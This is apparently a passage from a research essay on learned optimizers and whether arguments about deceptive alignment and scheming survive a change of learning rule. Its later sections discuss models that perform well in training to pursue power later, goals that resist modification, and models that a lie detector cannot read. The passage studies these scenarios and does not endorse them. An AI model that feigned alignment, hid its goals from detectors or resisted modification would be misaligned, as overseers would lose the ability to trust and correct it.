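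On neural networks, they meta-trained STAR and the original optimizer for 2,000 inner steps. The original diverged on longer runs, while STAR kept working for almost 100 times as many steps. They then tested a version of STAR, meta-trained only on a small Fashion-MNIST classifier, on 16 other tasks. One was a transformer with 175 times as many parameters, trained for 5 times as many steps as in meta-training. The original was unstable on almost all of the tasks, while STAR was often about as good as Adam with a tuned learning rate.

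The learned proposal's contribution to this success is less clear. A simpler optimizer with only the built-in term and a learned step size was also stable and sometimes beat STAR. STAR's results also depended on the strength of weight decay in meta-training, and the best strength varied by task. Removing the built-in term made meta-training slower and usually worse, while dividing by gradient size had mixed effects on new tasks.

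The theorem doesn't cover STAR, whose learned part is a nonlinear network that depends on much more than the current gradient. It also can't be used to study implicit bias, because it assumes a loss that curves upwards in every direction and so has only one minimum. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that steady descent may not be the best bias for neural networks.

### A designed rule as a fallback

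Another approach is to leave the learned optimizer unconstrained and check its output. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) has the learned optimizer and gradient descent each propose new weights, then keeps the weights with the lower loss. An earlier guard by Heaton and others instead accepted a learned step if an SGD step taken after it would be small enough, which requires an extra gradient calculation each time.

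Vítků and colleagues prove that the guarded optimizer converges to the minimum if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped (strongly convex) and the learning rate is suitable. Gradient descent alone would lower the loss by a certain fraction at every step, and the guard never accepts a step worse than that, so the proof holds even if the learned network is a black box.

The proof assumes that the guard compares exact losses, which would mean going through the whole dataset at every step. In practice, Vítků and colleagues run both optimizers for 10 steps on the same batches and then compare them on 10 new batches. They need the 10-step trial because their learned optimizer often raised the loss considerably before lowering it, so a guard that checked every step would have rejected it.

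Vítků and colleagues tested the guard with an LSTM optimizer meta-trained on 100-step runs. On its own training task, the unguarded optimizer was fastest at first but started to diverge after about 1,000 steps. The guarded version was as fast early on, then switched to SGD and kept improving. On a new dataset, the guarded version also started to diverge, after about 20,000 steps. They suspect that the loss was so low by then that random differences between batches outweighed the difference between the two proposals. The guarantee failed because its main assumption stopped holding at a point in training when a guard is most needed.

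Metz and colleagues released a version of VeLO with "guard rails". If a user plans more than 150,000 steps, the software combines gradients from several steps so that VeLO makes fewer than 150,000 updates. It also offers optional weight decay. No theorem supports either measure, but both address failures observed in VeLO.

### Ranking the guarantees

Lion's theory covers the most, followed by the guard, the stability theorem and the bound for Celo2. Their order is almost reversed if we rank them by how little they assume:

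| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Stability | Convergence | Size of the weights | Choice of solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion with weight decay | Known formula, smooth loss, settings matched to run length | Yes | To a point satisfying first-order conditions | Each weight within $1/\lambda$ | Rules out solutions beyond the limit |
| Loss guard | Bowl-shaped loss, exact comparison | Yes | To the minimum | No separate limit | Only one solution exists |
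| Harrison and colleagues' theorem | Quadratic loss, fixed symmetric $P$ | Yes | If the limits hold strictly and there is no noise | No separate limit | Only one solution exists |
| Norm bound for Celo2 | Normalized steps, weight decay above zero | Of the weights, not the loss | No | RMS within $1/\alpha$ | Rules out solutions beyond the limit |

Only the norm bound applies to a learned optimizer as people use it on a large model, and it is the least informative about what the model learns. The strongest results on which solution an optimizer reaches are for the variants of Lion with a built-in penalty, where a person can read the preference directly from the formula.

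## Which arguments about training survive an unknown learning rule?

AI safety researchers want to know which goals a capable model will have after training, but none of the guarantees in the previous section covers this. Testing the model may not reveal its goals either. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a model that performs well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. During training, it behaves exactly like a model that has the intended goal. Which of the two training produces then depends on inductive bias, meaning everything apart from the data that makes training favour one solution over another. This includes the architecture and the implicit bias of the learning rule.

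Hubinger illustrates the problem with a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Either colour or shape alone would separate them perfectly. When someone swaps the colours, the network always classifies by colour.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. For goal-directed models that are somewhat more capable than people and understand their own situation, he estimates a probability of about 25% that training with basic current methods would produce a schemer. He and Hubinger reason from how gradient descent builds a model. Three of the arguments they discuss are good test cases for what happens when the learning rule changes.

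### Do simple solutions win?

In one of Hubinger's scenarios, training finds the simplest model that fits the data. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for pursuing goals and a goal. The picture and the procedure must be about equally good in any model that performs well, so the difference in simplicity comes from the goal. A model with the intended goal has to encode that goal, which may be complicated, while a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. There are also many more such goals, which favours deception too. Hubinger adds that deceptive models are slower, because they have to infer what their trainers want, and that researchers understand these biases poorly.

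Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that similar counting would prove that neural networks never generalize. In an experiment they cite, networks learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and nearly all functions that get the 992 examples right give wrong answers on the rest. The networks generalized anyway, so training doesn't pick evenly among these functions.

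Defenders of the counting argument replied in the comments that it should count settings of the weights rather than functions. A simple function leaves many weights free to take any value, so more settings produce it than produce a complex one. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalize, and the defenders think it still predicts that most of the goals a model could end up with are bad.

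*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to show why the choice of what to count matters. The paradox concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. A count gives a probability only if we know how the items are sampled, and in training that depends partly on the learning rule.

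The simplicity argument therefore has three premises:

- Several kinds of model do equally well in training. This depends on the data and the loss.
- One kind is simpler, or more settings of the weights produce it. This depends on the architecture and on how people choose the starting weights.
- Training reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their simplicity or their share of the settings. This is a claim about the rule's bias.

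The main evidence for the premise about the rule comes from Chris Mingard and colleagues, whose work Hubinger and Carlsmith both discuss. Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD behaves approximately like a procedure that draws random starting weights until one draw fits the training data.

We can check this exactly in the two-weight problem, $w_1+2w_2=5$. Suppose the starting weights come from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rare draws that fit the equation cluster around $(1,2)$, with a spread of 0.1 along the line of solutions. Gradient descent from random starts gives exactly the same distribution, because it moves the weights at right angles to the line and so leaves their position along it unchanged. The premise is therefore exactly true of gradient descent. It is badly wrong for sign descent, which, with the same model and data, ends up around $(1.67,\,1.67)$.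 That is more than seven standard deviations away, and among draws that fit, solutions there are about a trillion times rarer than at $(1,2)$.

The rule's bias also determines whether small differences in simplicity matter. Carlsmith supposes that a model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits can specify any of them, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, which is far too little to improve performance noticeably. But if a rule halved a solution's probability for every extra bit, a 50-bit difference would make the simpler goal about $10^{15}$ times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD has such a bias, and nobody knows whether VeLO or Celo2 does.

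### Do early goals last?

Hubinger's other scenario depends on the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to go right instead, because the coin was always at the right edge. A more capable model might later learn that it is in training. Hubinger argues that a simple change could then turn its proxy into a long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever, and that the model would perform well so that it could pursue this goal after training.

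At that point, he says, the proxy crystallizes. Any long-term goal would produce the same performance, so the gradient no longer changes the proxy, except through regularization.

Carlsmith doubts that goals would stay so fixed. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for a fortune to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it. The altruist may come to love well-stacked bricks, because the brain changes that improve his skill also affect what he cares about. Carlsmith also reports Katja Grace's objection that if performance doesn't depend on which long-term goal a model has, nothing keeps that goal fixed, so it could drift from paperclips to staples.

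The same reasoning can be reassuring. SGD has to change a model's goal from "gold coins in this episode" to "gold coins forever" through tiny steps that each improve the reward. Carlsmith notes that it isn't clear such a path exists, since a slightly longer time horizon may bring none of the benefits of scheming.

The persistence argument relies on four premises:

- The model acquires a rough goal before it understands its training. This depends mainly on the data and the loss, though a rule can also affect what a model learns first.
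- The weights that hold the goal are separate from the ones that training is still improving. This is partly a matter of architecture.
- Each step is small. This depends on the particular rule.
- Weights that stop affecting the loss stop changing. This depends on the use of gradients and on what the rule does with them.

### Does training remove whatever raises the loss?

Carlsmith sees hope in the fact that a model that doesn't yet understand it is in training will pursue a long-term goal openly, even when this lowers its reward, and training will then weaken the goal. Developers can create situations that expose such goals. A model that has already become a schemer has to plan and check whether it is time to act. If this extra reasoning hurts its performance, training could gradually turn it into a model that simply seeks reward.

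The video-game experiment gives some support to this argument. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of training episodes corrected the agent's behaviour. This change to the training data meant that pursuing the wrong goal earned the agent less reward.

The removal argument needs the following to be true:

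- The behaviour occurs in training and costs something there. This depends on the data and the loss.
- The rule lowers the loss, including the small part that comes from this behaviour. This depends on the rule and on whether it receives an error signal.
- The rule can get from the current weights to better ones in the time available. This depends on the architecture, the loss and the length of the run, as well as the size of the rule's steps.

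If a schemer's extra reasoning doesn't measurably hurt its performance in training, no learning rule, whether SGD or VeLO, will remove that reasoning for hurting performance.

### Changing the rule

Changing the learning rule doesn't affect the support for premises about data, loss and architecture. The table covers the other premises. These verdicts are inferences from the rules' designs and the tests described in earlier sections, since nobody has tested them on a model's goals.

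| Premise | Lion | Celo2 | VeLO | Local rule without an error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reaches solutions in proportion to their simplicity or share of settings | Fails with two weights, unknown in deep networks | Unknown | Unknown | Fails, since the rule doesn't aim to fit the answers |
| Each step is small | Holds | Holds | No guarantee | Holds only while activity stays limited |
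| Weights that stop affecting the loss stop changing | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Updates lower the loss | Holds on average | Holds in tests so far | Holds by the end of familiar kinds of run | Fails |

The persistence argument fails for Lion. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient of 0.001, and then the loss stops depending on it, so its gradient becomes exactly zero. Lion's momentum shrinks by 1% per step but keeps its sign, and Lion uses only the sign, so the weight keeps moving at full speed until the momentum is too small for the computer to store. In single precision, on hardware that rounds the tiniest values to zero, this takes about 8,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight moves by about 0.8, which is very large compared with a typical weight in a language model. Adam divides its momentum by an average that shrinks more slowly, so the same weight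 moves by only about 0.0009.

Weight decay makes the same premise false for AdamW. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1, a weight with no gradient shrinks to 37% of its original value in 100,000 steps. Hubinger's exception for regularization therefore covers a lot of ordinary training.

Celo2 also uses weight decay in language modelling, and it rescales every update to a fixed size. So if all the gradients in a tensor become a thousand times smaller, the steps stay the same size until the schedule reduces them. Small steps don't guarantee that early learning survives either, because they can add up. In the largest Celo2 run, their total could have been more than eight times the typical starting size of a weight in the largest matrices.

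VeLO's step sizes vary enormously, and the training loss can rise in the middle of a run. Nothing in its design makes the update zero when the gradient is zero. If VeLO can take large steps in the relevant weights, it might erase an early proxy, which weakens the argument that such proxies persist as a reason for worry. But it might also move the model directly to a long-term goal that gradient descent couldn't reach by small improvements, which weakens the same argument as a reassurance.

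A local rule can make early habits last for a different reason. Hebb's rule strengthens connections between active neurons whether or not this helps, so a habit that the network often uses may become stronger. The removal argument fails here because the rule receives no information about the loss. If a local rule includes an error signal, as some learned plasticity rules do, the argument applies to the extent that this signal matches the true gradient.

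The removal argument seems to hold up well for Lion. Suppose a behaviour slightly raises the loss, which shifts Lion's averaged gradient by a tenth of its standard deviation. Lion's update then has the right sign about 54% of the time, so on average the weight moves in the right direction at 8% of full speed. This can be faster than under gradient descent, whose steps shrink with the gradient.

The argument that training removes behaviour that hurts performance is less reliable for VeLO. VeLO was meta-trained to minimise the training loss at the end of the run, so a model halfway through training may still have such behaviour, even if it would disappear later. In reinforcement learning, models trained with VeLO earned less reward than those trained with Adam, and VeLO also did poorly in very long runs. The argument is therefore weakest for VeLO in these two settings, which are the ones that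 worry safety researchers most.

### The case that the rule matters little

Some experiments suggest that the architecture and the loss landscape explain most of generalization, which would make these differences between rules unimportant. Mingard and colleagues compared the probability that gradient descent reaches a particular solution with the probability that randomly drawn starting weights produce it, counting only draws that fit the training data. The two probabilities were similar. According to Carlsmith, they also found that untrained networks with random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones.

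In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping and colleagues (2021) removed the randomness of SGD by computing every gradient on the whole training set. With added regularization, their networks were about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as ones trained with SGD.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found networks without using gradients. One of their methods drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. On very small training sets, these networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD. The method is impractical for larger sets. If a random network's guess on each of 20 two-class examples were a coin flip, finding a network that gets them all right would take about a million tries.

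These results help to explain an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, described by Belrose and Pope. The team rewarded a network for mistakes on held-out data and found weights that fit the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These bad solutions were usually close to the good ones that SGD finds, and Belrose and Pope call it miraculous that SGD avoids them. If random guessing avoids them too, they probably occupy very little of weight space, and no special property of SGD is needed to explain the result.

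There is also good evidence that the choice of optimizer matters. Ruan and colleagues found differences in robustness between models trained with Muon and Adam, although those models may not have trained equally far. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with different values of the exponent that controls how strongly Adam rescales each weight's gradient. A higher exponent reduced the loss on most images. It also changed which images were hard and could increase the loss on the hardest ones, which an average over all images could hide.

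Pascanu and colleagues also question whether the benefits of larger networks would carry over to every learning rule. Larger networks often generalize better, possibly because they have more solutions close to their small starting weights. A rule that takes very large steps or doesn't search locally may not end up at one of these solutions, so it might lose this benefit. Rules such as VeLO make this a practical concern.

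Differences between training runs are harder to interpret. Hubinger cites a study of BERT, an early language model, in which copies fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently. He takes this as evidence that the path of training matters. But Carlsmith points out that the result is compatible with Mingard and colleagues' account, because random draws would also produce different models. To show that the learning rule matters, we would need many runs with each of two rules and a consistent difference between the two groups.

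The landscape experiments give convincing evidence about why networks generalize at all, but much weaker evidence about goals, because they mostly measure accuracy on new examples that resemble the training data. If the coin is always at the right end of the level, a model trained to reach it scores the same whether it learned to get the coin or to go right. Even if architecture excludes nearly all the useless solutions, the learning rule could still determine which of these two the model learns.

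Researchers could repeat Mingard and colleagues' comparison with Celo2 on small networks, using the same architecture, data and starting weights. If Celo2 reached each solution about as often as random draws did, the simplicity argument would be much easier to extend to Celo2. The test with coloured shapes would take even less compute.

### Theory is thin for Adam too

Someone could reply that learned optimizers change little, because nobody has a theory of what Adam does in a large model either. Hubinger says he based his choice of two scenarios on a patchwork of experiments. Carlsmith says the argument that persuades him is a "hazy counting argument", which he describes as informal and unprincipled. If the case never rested on theorems about SGD, losing those theorems weakens it little, and researchers can repeat the experiments with the new rule.

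The reply is largely right, but repeating the experiments would take more work than it implies. Researchers have trained a huge number of models with SGD and Adam for other reasons, and safety researchers can use the evidence from that work. Hubinger's examples include grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic seems to learn nothing useful for a long time and then suddenly finds the exact solution. He takes this as a sign that training ends in the same place whatever happens early on. It is unknown whether VeLO or Celo2 would produce the same late change, and researchers have no comparable experience with either.

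Small experiments are also less informative about learned rules than about Adam. Adam's formula is the same for a model of any size, though its effects can still change with scale. VeLO did worse on models much larger than those in its meta-training, so a small test may miss behaviour that appears only in large models. This is less of a concern for Celo2, because its fixed normalization limits how much its steps can change.

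Results for one learned rule may not apply to another. Adam is a single published formula, but two meta-training runs with the same code can produce different rules. Researchers would have to test the exact rule a developer plans to use, and retest it after any further meta-training.

Safety researchers have published very little about learned optimizers in 2025 and 2026. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* mainly argues that we need to know how training selects a model, but it doesn't discuss learned optimizers. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* describes the central thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as a claim about AIs trained with methods similar to current ones. Celo2 probably counts as similar, since it follows gradients and resembles Muon, but a local rule with no gradient might not. How similar a rule has to be depends on the argument's premises.

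### Could developers choose the bias?

Developers can also, in principle, use the meta-objective to choose which solutions a learned rule favors. Pascanu and colleagues propose something similar for designed optimizers. They point out that developers who start from a large pretrained model usually can't change its architecture but can change the algorithm that fine-tunes it.

So far this has worked only weakly, as in the experiments with corrupted images. Safety properties would be harder to target, since meta-training tasks are tiny. An image classifier like those in Celo2's meta-training has neither long-term goals nor the ability to recognize that it is in training, so the outer loop can't reward the absence of either. Developers would have to reward a simpler property, such as resistance to noise, and hope that it had the right effect on much larger models.

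Meta-training on capable models would remove this obstacle but create another. By Hubinger's definition, a deceptive model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one during training, so the outer loop would need a test that can tell them apart, perhaps one that detects lies from a model's internal activity.

Carlsmith warns against training models on such a test, because training could produce models that sincerely but wrongly believe they are trustworthy. He recommends keeping lie detectors for final testing. A meta-objective that includes the detector would indirectly go against this advice. The inner loop would never use the detector's output, but the outer loop would keep whichever learning rules produced models that passed. That could favour rules that produce honest models, but it could also favour rules that produce models the detector can't read. Developers would then need a second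 detector, used in neither loop, for final testing.

A more modest use of the meta-objective seems realistic. Safety researchers could vary the learning rule's bias in a controlled way, which is hard to do with Adam, by training pairs of learned optimizers that differ only in their meta-objective.

### Learned optimizers and mesa-optimizers

"Learned optimizer" is easy to confuse with "mesa-optimizer", a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019). A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective. The paper's definition, as Belrose and Pope quote it, requires that objective to be "explicitly represented within the system".

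Suppose we train a chess-playing model with Celo2, a learned optimizer. Celo2 receives gradients and returns changes to the model's weights, and we can delete it when training ends. If the finished model chooses its moves by searching through many options and scoring them against an internal goal, the model is a mesa-optimizer. Adam could also produce a mesa-optimizer, and Celo2 could train a model that does no search.

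A learned optimizer could itself be a mesa-optimizer if its network searched through possible weight changes for the one that best served an internal goal. No evidence shows that VeLO or Celo2 does this. Celo2's tiny network has little capacity for such a search. VeLO's LSTM has more, but nobody has worked out what it computes.

The classic argument that a mesa-optimizer would protect its goals doesn't fit these rules well either. Carlsmith quotes the 2019 paper's reasoning that a mesa-optimizer has an incentive to avoid modification if its goal extends beyond the next weight update. To act on that incentive, it would have to know that it could be modified. VeLO's inputs describe the inner run, such as its progress, loss and gradients, but not the outer loop that modifies VeLO.

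Even in a system that does search, the internal goal may be a poor guide to behaviour. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that, with enough proposals, the chosen plan would exploit the classifier's errors, for example by cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than be a clever plot to prevent lawsuits. Their argument depends on the classifier being crude, so it doesn't show that a system with a better internal model of the world would be equally harmless.

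When Adam trains a mesa-optimizer, the training loss may not capture the intended goal, and the model may learn a different goal that fits the same loss. A learned optimizer adds two more possible problems. The meta-objective may reward a rule for something other than what its developers wanted, and the rule may have biases that nobody chose. The rule can also affect which goal the model learns.
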